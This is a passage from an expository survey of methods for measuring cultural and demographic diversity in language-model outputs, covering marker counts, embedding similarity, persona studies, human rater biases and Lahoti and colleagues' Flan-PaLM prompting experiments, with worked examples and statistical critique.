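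The researchers pooled 500 texts for each prompt. They tested seven models in 13 languages, on 19 countries and six topics. Llama 3 had the highest average diversity, with 36.7 different items, and DeepSeek-V3 the lowest, with 14.6. One set of English texts about Americans and books clearly lacked variety, since *To Kill a Mockingbird* appeared in 499 of the 500 texts.

A count of different items can also hide such repetition. If 400 texts mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird* and the other 100 each mentioned a different book, the diversity score would be 101, but the effective number of books, calculated from entropy, would be about 4. Since the pipeline already records every mention, an evaluator could report both.

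Prompts in a country's own language produced slightly more variety on average (26.5 items against 23.6), with many exceptions. Naming the country raised specificity most when the prompt was in English. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models respond more strongly to cultural cues in English, though better coverage of English names in Wikidata could contribute to this result. They dropped Hausa and Yoruba because the open models wrote very poor text in both, so the study can't show how a model writing in Yoruba would describe dinner for a character with a Yoruba name, such as Kemi.

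Consensus averaged between 0.11 and 0.21, depending on the model. For example, if texts in two languages mention 30 foods each and have ten in common, the score is 0.2. Zhao and colleagues interpret high consensus as a sign of stable cultural knowledge. But an evaluator interested in variety might welcome low consensus, because it may mean that each language adds something new.

### Classifying the outlook

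Some answers reflect a particular culture's view, for example on what children owe their parents, without mentioning dishes or place names. *WorldView-Bench* (2025) tests for this with 175 questions, 25 for each of seven cultural perspectives. OpenAI's o1 model generated the questions and people checked them. One perspective draws on the Quran, the Hadith and scholars such as Al-Ghazali. Another, called "Others", combines marginalised, decolonial and interdisciplinary views, which have little in common beyond not fitting the other six categories.

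Once a judge has labelled the parts of an answer, an evaluator can calculate the share of each perspective and use the same scores as for people. If 80% of an answer takes one perspective and 20% another, its entropy is 0.72 bits, or 26% of the maximum for seven categories. This works for essays and advice, where a passage usually argues for a position, but the dinner story has no position to label. A judge forced to choose might label it Christian because of the grace or African because of Lagos, relying on the markers that this method should avoid.

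### Rating how well the details fit

A judge can also rate each marker's relevance to several cultures. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, had 12 models write stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations, in English, French and Chinese. A model judge rated every marker from 1 to 7 for its relevance to each of three contexts, one per language. The researchers averaged the ratings within each text, so that a text with many markers would not dominate, and calculated

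A = r(own) − ½[r(other 1) + r(other 2)],

where r is the average rating for a context. A positive score means that the markers fit the context of the text's own language better than the other two.

Suppose the contexts for the dinner story are Nigeria, Italy and China. A judge rates "Lagos" and "jollof rice" 7 for Nigeria and 1 for the other two, and rates "pizza" 3, 7 and 2 respectively. The averages are 5.7, 3.0 and 1.3, so the story's score for Nigeria is 3.5. Removing "Lagos" lowers that score to 2.25, a drop of more than a third.

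Feng and colleagues found an average advantage of between 2.4 and 4.8 points for every combination of language and genre. To find out how much of this advantage came from names and wording, they trained a classifier to guess the language of each marker's source text. It was right 99% of the time with the original markers, 72% after they were translated into English, and 56% when the names were also masked. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

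Much of the apparent cultural content was therefore easy to recognise from surface clues. But 56% is well above chance, and masking a name such as Paris removes real information about the setting as well as the clue. The results also cover few texts, since only 6.6% of the stories and news reports contained a marker that met the researchers' criteria. Human raters agreed only moderately with the model judge.

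Feng and colleagues acknowledge that relevance is also different from authenticity. Jollof rice is relevant to Nigeria whether or not the scene around it is believable. To rate depth or authenticity, an evaluator has to ask someone who knows such families whether the grandmother's question and the covered plate seem realistic.

### The dispute over surface markers

Some evaluators use markers because anyone can repeat the count and compare a hundred countries on the same scale. Li and colleagues also argue that automatic extraction can cover cultures for which good human annotators are hard to find. If every study needed local experts, researchers might keep studying the same few countries.

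Critics reply that food, dress and names miss meaning and context. The most revealing detail in the dinner story is probably the covered plate, which could show respect for an older relative, affection, or the family's impatience with him, but none of the counts above would include it. Changing Kemi to Carmen, Lagos to Seville, jollof rice to paella and Tunde to Javier would make every marker Spanish except the pizza and perhaps the grace, but the family would behave exactly as before. A model that wrote this story for every country, with only these kinds of changes, would score well on a count of markers even though it described the same household each time.

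In 2025, Rida Qadri and colleagues proposed "thick" evaluation as an alternative. The name echoes "thick description", the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's term for explaining an act through what it means to the people involved. In a thick evaluation, people from a culture discuss what the details of the output mean to them, instead of just checking which details appear. For the dinner story, they might discuss whether a family in Lagos would start without the uncle, and who would normally serve him.

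Such judgements are expensive. Li and colleagues' design produced 264,000 completions. Having one person read each for a minute would take 4,400 hours and cost £66,000 at £15 an hour, the minimum rate Feng and colleagues paid the people who rated their markers. The judgements are also hard to compare. Readers in Nigeria may be stricter than readers in Korea, in which case the same rating would not mean the same quality. A panel from Lagos also can't represent all of Nigeria.

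The two sides are partly defending different claims. A marker count can establish that a model keeps naming the same novel or calls some countries' clothes "traditional" far more than others', but not that the model understands a culture. An evaluator with a limited budget can count markers in every text and pay knowledgeable readers to interpret a small sample. Part of that sample should be random, because texts with ordinary counts can also go wrong. A simple test to follow up on the swapped names is to mask the markers and check whether the stories for different countries still differ.

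### Many groups, one pattern

A model can also include many groups but portray the members of each group the same way. Suppose it writes ten stories for each of ten nationalities, and all ten Nigerian stories are about a proud grandmother passing on a recipe. Entropy across nationalities is at its maximum, but the Nigerian characters don't vary.

Embedding similarity is the usual way to detect this. Texts with similar content get similar embeddings, or lists of numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For n texts about one group, the average distance is

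D = [2 / n(n − 1)] × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)),

where the sum covers every pair of texts. If three stories have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, D is 0.2. A low value means that the stories are alike.

In 2024, Lee, Montgomery and Lai measured similarity between texts and found that a leading model wrote more uniform stories about marginalised racial and gender groups than about dominant ones. They linked this to a bias psychologists have observed in people. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on six newer models, using 30-word stories about Black and white men and women. Stories about Black people were more alike than those about white people in five models and less alike in one. Stories about women were more alike than those about men in five models, though the exception was a different model. In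 all three GPT models, stories about white men varied most, followed by those about Black men, white women and Black women.

The direction of the differences was fairly consistent, but some were small, with coefficients for race of little more than 0.01. The statistics probably overstate the certainty, because the regression used pairs of stories and each story belongs to many pairs. Models may also mention race more often when a character is Black. Stories about Black characters would then share a word that the others lack, which would raise their similarity even if the plots were equally varied.

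Earlier work by Lee found that the bias persisted at higher temperatures, and Lee and Jeon's results help explain why. They measured how uncertain each model was about its next word and found no difference between men and women in any model. For race, they found robust differences in only two models, and these were in opposite directions. The stories were still more alike for some groups, even though next-word uncertainty was about the same for each group.

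### Finding the repeated words

Embeddings show that texts are alike but not what they have in common. For that, researchers look for distinctive words, which one group's texts use significantly more often than another's. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, use a score that compares the odds of a word in the two sets of texts. Let c₁ and c₂ be the number of times the word appears in each set, and p the number of times it appears in the full corpus. With a₁ = c₁ + p and a₂ = c₂ + p, the score is

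δ = [log(a₁ / (N₁ + P − a₁)) − log(a₂ / (N₂ + P − a₂))] / √(1/a₁ + 1/a₂),

where N₁, N₂ and P are the total numbers of words in the two sets and the full corpus. Adding p stops a rare word from getting an extreme score by chance. A score above 1.96 counts as distinctive.

Suppose "heritage" appears 50 times in 10,000 words about one group and 10 times in 10,000 words about another, and these two sets are the whole corpus. The score is about 3.0. With a tenth as much text and the same rates (five uses and one), the score is 0.9. Longer texts therefore produce more distinctive words, so an evaluator comparing the number of such words between groups should use equal amounts of text.

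In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of measure to self-descriptions that five open models wrote in the role of people from 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. Before comparing the texts, they deleted the demographic words that the models had repeated from the prompt, which reduces the problem with Lee and Jeon's stories. Non-binary personas still had the least varied self-descriptions and the most distinctive words, while male personas were among the most varied. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also did worse than those from other ethnic groups.

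The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Models stereotyped less when the prompt gave the persona's details in an interview format, or used a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman". A score for within-group variety therefore applies to a model under a particular prompt. Comparing names with explicit descriptions needs some care, because Lutz and colleagues collected ten answers for each of ten names but 100 answers for a single explicit description, and using ten different names could add variety by itself.

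### 1,512 personas and 126 people

To compare models with people directly, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked 126 Americans six questions, such as "Please describe your average day", and collected 756 answers. They then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 to answer as each of these people under four conditions, which ranged from giving only the person's race to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas (126 people × 3 models × 4 conditions) and 9,072 answers.

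The distinctive words of the Hispanic personas included "abuela", "salsa", "arroz" and "heritage", while those of the Hispanic participants included "technical", "science", "god" and "design". For Asian personas they included "immigrant" and "kimchi", and for Asian participants "math", "anime" and "games". A count of cultural markers would have rated the personas culturally richer than the people they imitated.

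In the 2025 version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues print sample answers about Black women from all four conditions. Each one contains "resilience" or "resilient", including the one about an engineer, which was based on a full profile. The human answer beside them, which mentions neither race nor heritage, is by a single parent of five who volunteers as a patient advocate and jokes about spending too much time in doctors' offices.

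The table shows the average distance between answers within each group, when the models knew only the person's race.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.10 | 1.91 |

The formula as printed has a maximum of about 1 for a large set of texts, so it can't have produced these values, and they are useful only for comparison. The gap between models and people is partly a result of the design, because each human group consists of more than 20 different people, while the models received the same race-only prompt repeatedly. The differences between groups are more informative. The human groups are about equally varied, but the models' answers are much more varied for white personas than for the rest.

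Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report a "novelty" score, which was higher for the minority personas. The score is twice the absolute difference between a group's average distance and that of the whole corpus, so a group can score high by being unusually uniform. The minority personas appear to have scored high for this reason, because the five groups' novelty scores rank in exactly the reverse order of their diversity scores. Novelty therefore repeats the diversity result and shouldn't count as additional evidence.

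Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report, however, that Sethi and colleagues found in 2025 that generated personas showed no significant linguistic bias, and concluded that models can describe people in varied vocabulary. The two findings are compatible, since a model can tell the same story of struggle and pride in many different words.

A harder problem for the persona comparison is that the models' prompts included each person's race, while the participants' questions didn't mention it. A person told to write as "a 32-year-old Black woman" might also assume that race should feature in the answer. Giving the models full profiles did raise their overall diversity score from 1.62 to 1.71, but the human score was 1.91. Researchers could separate the models' tendencies from the effect of the instruction by asking a second group of people to respond to the same persona prompts.

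## Asking human raters who is represented

Human raters can do any part of the measurement, from labelling one character to judging a whole answer. What their judgements mean depends on which part they do.

### Three tasks

Suppose a model writes a hospital story with ten characters. An evaluator can ask a rater to label each character's gender, ethnicity or religion, then score these labels the same way as a classifier's. The rater doesn't need an opinion on what diversity is. Labelling is slow, and it ignores how important each character is unless the form includes a question about it.

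A rater can also score the whole story, for example from 1 to 5 for diversity. This captures an overall impression, including things that no category covers. But one rater may give a story a 3 and another a 4, and the evaluator can't tell whether they noticed different things or use the scale differently.

Side-by-side rating avoids this problem, because the rater only has to say which of two answers is more diverse. But the result is relative. An answer with two women among ten people beats an answer with none, so a model could win every comparison and still write mostly about men.

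### Seven options and an undefined word

Lahoti and colleagues used side-by-side rating because they wanted a stable measure of a subjective quality. Their form shows a prompt and two answers, and asks which "has greater diversity of the people and cultures represented". Raters choose from seven options, ranging from "Response 1 is much more diverse" to "Response 2 is much more diverse", which are scored from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. Three raters judge each pair, and their average is the pair's score.

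An average can hide disagreement among raters. Three mild preferences for the second answer (0.5, 0.5 and 0.5) give a score of 0.5, as do two strong preferences for it and one strong preference against it (1.5, 1.5 and −1.5). The paper reports no measure of agreement among the three raters, so readers can't tell how often such splits occurred.

One of the two answers always came from the unmodified model. Testing seven methods this way required seven sets of comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare the methods and the unmodified model with one another. However, no rater compared two of the methods directly. If the unmodified model is very weak, several methods may beat it easily and get similar scores, even if raters would see a clear difference between them.

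A separate question asks which answer is more helpful. Without it, a rater who liked a longer or better-written answer could only express that by calling it more diverse. Asking both makes this less likely, but a good impression of an answer can still influence both ratings. Evaluators should also randomise the positions of the two answers, in case raters tend to favour one side.

Lahoti and colleagues did not define diversity in their instructions or limit it to particular attributes, because they wanted to avoid imposing their own view on the raters. But they gave explanations and examples and answered raters' questions, and any example suggests a definition. If the examples mostly concerned gender, raters would probably look for gender. Researchers who leave the word undefined should therefore publish their examples along with the rating form.

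The question also covers people and cultures together. A list of ten male chefs from ten countries represents more cultures than a list of five American men and five American women, but only one gender. Two raters could disagree about which list is more diverse while agreeing on every fact about them. Asking about people and cultures separately would show where the raters differ.

One practical benefit of the open wording was that Lahoti and colleagues could use the same form for 125 prompts about culture, such as "What are your favorite cities?", for which their automated metrics did not work.

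Of the 30 raters, 16 lived in Latin America, ten in Southeast Asia and four in Central Europe, with none in North America or Africa. Twenty were aged between 20 and 30. The published description also covers education, but not gender or ethnicity, the two attributes that the automated metrics measured. The raters may have been good judges of how the answers looked to young people in their own regions, but their ratings can't show how the answers looked to Black Americans, for example.

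### What readers notice

Texts often imply an identity without stating it, and human raters can recognise the clues. A surgeon who fasts until sunset during Ramadan is probably Muslim, and a man who phones his husband is probably not straight. A program that searches for the words "Muslim" and "gay" would miss both. Model judges can probably recognise many of these clues too, so human raters have a larger advantage over name lists and word counts than over model judges.

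Readers also understand irony. When a character says, "Our board is very diverse, we have three Johns and a Jonathan", a reader can tell that the line is ironic and describes four men, whereas a word search would match "diverse" and miss the irony.

Raters can also recognise tokenism, which simple counts miss. If nine male surgeons make all the decisions in the hospital story and the only woman brings them coffee, a rater can give it a lower score than if she ran the department. But the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the woman's role was the reason, so the form should ask raters to explain their scores.

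Raters may also count attributes that the evaluator forgot, if they know enough to notice them. Flan-PaLM's revised list of chief executives included Tim Cook, who is openly gay. The automated labels ignored sexual orientation, but a rater who knew Cook was gay could take it into account. Similarly, in the Indian wedding stories, a reader from Rajasthan might infer a family's caste from a surname that would mean nothing to a reader from Brazil.

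### What readers miscount

People are worse at judging how common a group is. Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* describes 12 experiments that Rasha Kardosh and colleagues published in 2022, with 942 participants in the United States and Israel. In the American experiments, participants saw grids of 100 photographs of Black and white faces. They typically viewed 20 grids for two seconds each, then estimated each group's share. Across all 12 experiments, 82.6% of participants overestimated the minority's share.

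The table shows average estimates for three shares of Black faces. The last two rows use white participants' estimates. We can compare the entropy of each actual share with that of its estimate to see how much more diverse the grids would have seemed.

| Actual share (%) | Estimated share (%) | Actual entropy (bits) | Entropy of estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 43 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
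| 45 | 59 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The estimates rise with the actual shares, which suggests that people can tell which of two groups has more minority members. This favours side-by-side rating over scoring one answer. But a rater who wants an even split could still choose wrongly, because the grid with 25% Black faces seemed closer to even than the one with 45%. They seemed to be 7 and 9 percentage points away, although the true distances are 25 and 5.

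Psychologists disagree about why people overestimate minorities. One explanation is that people who are unsure of a number move their estimate towards what they expect a typical group size to be. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that this explanation is incomplete. Nobody expects a minority to exceed half the population, so moving towards that expectation could not turn 45% into 59%. They argue that rare faces also attract attention and stay in memory, and accept that both processes probably contribute.

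Researchers also dispute whether Black faces attract extra attention because Black people are a minority in American society. When white faces made up 25% of the grid, participants overestimated them too, but by less. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, point out that dark faces stand out more on a white background. They repeated the experiment with white and black backgrounds and found that the pattern depended on the background. Light and dark grey discs, which have no social meaning, produced a similar pattern. These results cast doubt on the social explanation, but the researchers agree with the basic finding that people overestimate whatever is rare.

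People also overlook groups that are absent. Nguyen (2021), in *Exploring the Ignored*, ran five experiments in which 3,234 participants rated the diversity of an organisation. Participants who saw information that drew attention to the absence of certain groups rated the organisation as less diverse than other participants did, although its makeup was identical. This held for both white and Latinx participants. Asking raters "Which groups are missing?" before asking about diversity would therefore probably lower the scores they give.

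Nearly all of this research is about faces, teams or organisations, so applying it to generated text is an inference. There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect in text. A rater with plenty of time can count a list of ten names, which nobody can do with 100 faces in two seconds. Text also lacks the visual contrast that Gayet and colleagues describe. The risk of misjudgement is greater with long stories or large batches of answers.

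However, text also makes minorities stand out. AlphaGalileo's *The Minority Dilemma in Media Reports* summarises a study led by Anna Schulte at Ruhr University Bochum, with more than 900 participants. News reports often mention that someone belongs to a minority but rarely that someone belongs to the majority, and AI does this even more. A story that mentions ethnicity only for its one Korean character can therefore mislead both raters and labelling software.

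Colin Wright's newsletter *Minority Absence* (2026) describes an experiment that did use text. Participants read an article about strokes that quoted six neurosurgeons. When all six were men, only 17% of readers noticed afterwards that there had been no women. When one was a woman, about 40% noticed her. These readers did not know that anyone would ask about gender, so raters who see the question beforehand should do better. But the result suggests that asking people about diversity after they have put the text away is unreliable.

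### The rater's own group

Raters can agree on who is in a group and still disagree about how diverse it is. In an example Newswise gives from research by Christopher Bauman and colleagues, one team has four white and two Asian members, and another has four white and two Black members. White people tend to see the teams as equally diverse, but African Americans do not see the first as diverse and Asians do not see the second as diverse. Both teams contain two races and two minority members, so neither entropy nor max-gap can distinguish them.

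*Diverse According to Whom*, the 2014 paper behind this example, links such judgements to people's concerns about how a group would treat them, since the absence of people like them may be a bad sign. The effect was stronger for Black than for Asian American participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Diversity Is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Readers do not have to work with a story's characters, so the effect may be weaker for text. But someone who uses a chatbot every day could reasonably care whether people like them ever appear in its output.

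Raters may also differ in what they mean by diversity. *Diversity is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a research paper with the same title as the magazine article, argues that majority group members may define diversity only by the number of minority members, and that minority members have a motive to also consider which positions minority members hold in the organisation. If that is right, the woman who brings the coffee would lower some raters' scores for the hospital story much more than others'.

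Ideology also affects what people count as diversity. Unzueta, Knowles and Ho, in *Diversity Is What You Want It to Be*, found that people who favour inequality between groups were more likely to count a mix of occupations as diversity when an organisation had little racial diversity. If raters aren't given a definition, one could call a list of ten white men in ten professions varied and another could call it uniform.

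People also differ in how many minority members a group needs before they call it diverse. Nguyen cites work by Felix Danbold and Miguel Unzueta, which found that people who favour inequality set a lower threshold. These thresholds directly affect ratings when a rater has to decide whether a single answer is diverse enough. They should matter less in side-by-side rating, because two people with different thresholds can still agree on which answer has more women.

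### Choosing the raters

The choice of raters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To find out how an answer looks to the public, the evaluator needs a sample of the public, including people who know little about the cultures described. Their impressions may be wrong, but readers will form the same ones. A national sample usually contains few people from small groups, so the evaluator may have to recruit extra members of those groups and adjust the weight of their ratings in the overall average.

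To find out whether people feel excluded or misrepresented, the evaluator has to ask members of the group concerned. They are more likely than other raters to notice that the only character like them is a servant, or that a story about their community could be about any community, although no one member can speak for the whole group.

Raters need relevant knowledge to answer questions of fact. A Chinese music journalist or a non-Chinese expert on Chinese pop would be better than American crowdworkers at checking whether the Chinese singers named in a text exist. For caste surnames, a rater's own caste matters less than how well they know the names used in the relevant state.

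Recruiting raters from the group being counted does not correct errors in counting. Kardosh's Black and white participants both judged a 25% share of Black faces to be about 43%. At the Hebrew University, where 9.3% of students were Palestinian Israelis, Jewish students estimated 32% and Palestinian students 36%. In the neurosurgeon experiment, women were as likely as men to miss the absence of women. Evaluators who need accurate shares should ask raters to label the characters one by one, whoever the raters are. The choice of raters matters most when they are asked to interpret a portrayal, such as by judging whether a character is a token.

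### When raters disagree

Suppose three people compare the diversity of two stories about offices. The first has four white and two Asian characters, and the second has four white and two Black characters. Following the pattern in Bauman's research, two white raters choose 0 and a Black rater prefers the second story by 1 point, so the average is 0.33. If an Asian rater with the opposite preference replaces the Black rater, the average becomes −0.33 and the first story is rated more diverse instead. A majority vote gives a tie both times and hides the third rater's preference.

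Raters can also disagree because one of them made a mistake. A rater may skip a paragraph, assume a male surgeon called Andrea is a woman, or click on the wrong side of the scale. The evaluator can test for mistakes by showing the same pair to the same rater a week later with the sides swapped. If the rater now prefers the other story, the original rating was mostly noise. If Black raters keep choosing one story and Asian raters the other, the difference is probably real. Asking raters for their reasons also helps the evaluator distinguish a mistake that needs correcting ("I thought Andrea was a woman") from a real difference in view ("nobody in this story looks like me").

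A majority vote treats all disagreement as error, which is sensible only if the raters are equally able to judge. Suppose three people rate a wedding story set in Uttar Pradesh. Two see a dozen different Indian names and call it diverse, but the third knows that all the surnames belong to dominant castes and calls it uniform. The majority label is "diverse", and it discards the judgement of the only rater who recognised what the surnames indicate about caste.

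Small groups of raters rarely win majority votes. If we draw panels of three at random from the pool of 30 raters that Lahoti and colleagues used, 64% of panels include nobody from Central Europe, and only 4% have a Central European majority. Latin Americans form the majority in 55%. Lahoti and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of taking a vote, which keeps a third of a lone rater's disagreement. They acknowledge that researchers still need to understand how raters' demographics affect their perception of diversity.

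A better solution is to publish the individual ratings along with an average for each sufficiently large group of raters. Readers can then see whether an answer seemed moderately diverse to everyone or very diverse to some and not at all to others. For questions that depend on knowledge, the evaluator can decide in advance whose judgement should prevail, and can have a local expert review every story on which raters disagree.

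### Judging similarity instead of assigning groups

All the tasks so far ask raters about categories or about diversity as a whole. Raters can also judge how much people seem to differ from one another. Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024) used such judgements in *Generalized People Diversity* to choose varied pictures of people for search results. Their method, PATHS, works with images, but the idea could apply to characters in a text.

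PATHS starts from a general model that places images and phrases in the same embedding space. The model represents each image as 1,408 numbers, which describe everything in the picture, including the background. To isolate the information about people, the researchers combined 100 nouns, such as "bride" and "doctor", with adjectives such as "Buddhist". They found the main directions in which the embeddings of these phrases varied, then removed those related to places such as beaches and offices. This left 12 numbers per image.

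The researchers then showed raters three images at a time and asked them to pick the one whose person differed most from the other two. Eight raters from four regions judged 30,000 sets of images, with one rater from each region judging each set. The researchers used these 120,000 judgements to adjust the 12 numbers so that people the raters considered similar were closer together. For example, an image of Gottfried Leibniz at a desk should be closer to one of Isaac Newton under a tree than to one of the mathematician Katherine Johnson at a desk.

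To test the method, a ranking program chose nine images out of 100 for each search. Raters compared these with the nine the program would have chosen for relevance alone and said whether they were more diverse, less diverse or about the same. The score is the percentage of "more diverse" ratings minus the percentage of "less diverse" ones. The table shows results for two sets of searches. The first covers occupations, and its images include many drawings and pictures in which people are small. The images in the second are mostly close-ups of a wide variety of people.

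| Basis for choosing images | Occupations | Varied close-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone and gender expression | +31.1 | +42.1 |
| General image embedding | −30.6 | +55.6 |
| PATHS | +57.4 | +53.6 |

The general embedding failed on occupations because it chose pictures that differed in style and setting but showed a less varied set of people. PATHS did well on both sets without anyone having to label the images by race, gender or disability. It also picked out people whom labels for skin tone and gender would not have distinguished, such as a bride in a wheelchair and a bride in traditional Chinese clothing.

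Raters also noticed differences in apparent gender more than differences in skin tone. In 100 sets of three images, one person differed from the other two in apparent gender and another in skin tone. Raters picked the person of a different gender in 81 sets and the person with a different skin tone in 11. A headscarf stood out even more. In two sets of three women, raters gave seven of their eight votes to a woman in a hijab and one to a woman with a different skin tone.

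A metric built on these judgements weights differences between people as the raters did. If a hijab counts for more than skin tone, a developer can raise the score by adding women in hijabs, even if Black women remain rare. Categories have weights too, but an evaluator can read and change them, whereas the weights in PATHS are hidden in the 12 numbers. The score also doesn't show which groups are missing, so an evaluator who wants to know the share of Black women still needs labels.

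The method still required some choice of attributes. A focus group of 18 experts, mostly based in the United States, selected the ones that guided the adjectives, including age, religion, disability and body type. Adding another attribute requires only new phrases, but someone has to think of that attribute first.

The human test was not fully independent either, because the same pool of eight people supplied the similarity judgements and rated the final results. PATHS may have learned their particular tastes, though this can't explain everything, since a version that used their judgements without the phrases performed poorly. All 120,000 judgements still came from these eight people, and raters from other places might have given different weight to a headscarf. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that such a small pool could not be varied in education, sexual orientation or body shape.

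PATHS also loses most of the disagreement between raters. It draws the same conclusion when all four raters pick the same image as when two pick it and the other two each pick a different one. The researchers suggest that future systems could model each rater separately to preserve minority views, but they warn that tailoring results to each user's idea of diversity could trap people in a bubble.

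For text, human raters could supply the similarity between each pair of characters that the Leinster–Cobbold measures need. Suppose a story has three characters, and raters give two of them a similarity of 0.8 to each other and the third a similarity of 0.2 to each of those two. The average over all nine pairings, counting each character's similarity to itself as 1, is 0.6, so the story has 1/0.6, or about 1.7, effective characters. The raters would have to score similarity directly, because picking the odd one out gives only relative information and forces them to choose someone even from three nearly identical men. They would also need instructions to ignore plot and writing style, which could distract them as backgrounds distracted the image model.

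## Where automated scores and human ratings agree and differ

Researchers often test an automated diversity score by checking whether people agree with it. Lahoti and colleagues did this by evaluating the same prompting methods with both automated scores and human ratings.

### Seven ways to prompt Flan-PaLM

Lahoti and colleagues wanted more diverse answers from Flan-PaLM without retraining it. They compared its ordinary answers with those it gave under seven methods:

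- **Instruction:** the prompt asks for an answer that "has diversity".
- **Step by step:** the prompt adds "Let's think step by step".
- **Examples:** the prompt begins with five sample questions, each answered with a long list of names.
- **Examples with reasoning:** a short written explanation precedes each sample list.
- **Critique with examples:** the model criticises its answer and rewrites it, guided by five worked examples. This adapts Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed for safety.
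- **Critique and vote:** the model writes five critiques of its answer and five rewrites that address them, then votes for the best rewrite. It sees no examples.
- **Critique and vote with examples:** the model follows the same steps, guided by the worked examples.

The table shows the automated results. More diverse answers have higher entropy and a lower max-gap.

| Method | Ethnicity entropy | Gender entropy | Ethnicity max-gap | Gender max-gap | Answers that name people (%) |
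|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 26 |
| Instruction | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 24 |
| Step by step | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 34 |
| Examples | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 80 |
| Examples with reasoning | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 86 |
| Critique with examples | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 56 |
| Critique and vote | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 93 |
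| Critique and vote with examples | 1.08 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 96 |

Just asking for diversity had almost no effect. Lahoti and colleagues found that combining several critiques helped much more than voting on the rewrites, but they tested these steps separately only with the automated metrics. An empty "other" category raises the max-gap, which makes the gender gaps look larger than they are.

Human raters then compared each method's answers with the unmodified model's, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. Positive scores favour the method.

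| Method | Diversity (95% interval) | Ratings of "more diverse" (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.029 (0.004 to 0.055) | 11.7 | 0.027 |
| Step by step | 0.066 (0.028 to 0.103) | 24.3 | 0.060 |
| Examples | 0.588 (0.539 to 0.638) | 68.3 | 0.591 |
| Examples with reasoning | 0.576 (0.533 to 0.618) | 74.7 | 0.529 |
| Critique with examples | 0.455 (0.399 to 0.511) | 46.2 | 0.422 |
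| Critique and vote | 0.837 (0.798 to 0.875) | 89.5 | 0.892 |
| Critique and vote with examples | 0.708 (0.678 to 0.738) | 92.7 | 0.663 |

The broad pattern is the same in both tables. Two methods barely changed the answers, and the other five clearly improved them.

### A significant correlation can be weak

Lahoti and colleagues also tested whether the difference between two answers' automated scores correlated with the raters' average score for that pair. The correlation was significant at the 5% level in every trial, which they took as "indicating the validity of our automated metrics". However, neither the paper nor its appendix gives the correlation coefficients. The paper also calls the statistic a "Pearson Rank correlation", which mixes the names of two different measures.

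Significance at the 5% level means that a correlation this strong would arise less than one time in twenty if the metric and the ratings were unrelated. It doesn't show how strong the correlation is. With n pairs, the weakest correlation that passes the test is roughly

2 / √n.

The published percentages are consistent with 600 ratings per method (200 pairs with three raters each). With that many pairs, a correlation of 0.14 would have been enough for statistical significance. A metric with that correlation would account for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, it would rank two pairs of answers in the same order as the raters about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The real correlations may be much higher, but readers can't tell.

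### Noticing whether there is a list

The unmodified model named nobody in 74% of its answers, so in many comparisons a rater could pick the more diverse answer just by noticing which one contained names. The next table tests this idea using figures calculated from the published averages. Lahoti and colleagues do not report these figures themselves. The last column excludes answers without names, which the metric scores as zero.

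| Method | Answers that name nobody (%) | Ratings of "equally diverse" (%) | Ethnicity entropy of answers with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 76 | 80 | 0.42 |
| Step by step | 66 | 59 | 0.15 |
| Examples | 20 | 26 | 0.96 |
| Examples with reasoning | 14 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Critique with examples | 44 | 51 | 0.68 |
| Critique and vote | 7 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Critique and vote with examples | 4 | 7 | 1.13 |

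For every method, the share of "equally diverse" ratings is within seven percentage points of the share of answers that name nobody. Across the seven methods, the human diversity score correlates at 0.97 with the share of answers that name people, and at 0.91 with both ethnicity entropy and gender entropy. Seven methods are too few to establish that naming people mattered more to raters than who was named. But the metric and the human ratings could agree this well mainly because answers without names score low on both.

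The methods also rank differently in the last column. Among answers that name people, plain examples score higher on ethnicity entropy than critique and vote (0.96 against 0.82), but the raters strongly preferred critique and vote (0.837 against 0.588). A better test of the metric would use only pairs in which both answers name people, preferably the same number of them.

### Why the top two methods swap places

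Critique and vote with examples ranked first on the automated metrics, with an ethnicity entropy of 1.08 against 0.76 for the version without examples. Human raters instead judged the version without examples more diverse, scoring it 0.837 against 0.708. The confidence intervals are far apart, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen.

The reversal appears only in the average scores. Raters called the method's answers more diverse than the unmodified model's 92.7% of the time when the method used examples, and 89.5% of the time when it didn't. But their preference was milder with examples. Ratings that favoured the method averaged about 0.77 with examples and 0.94 without.

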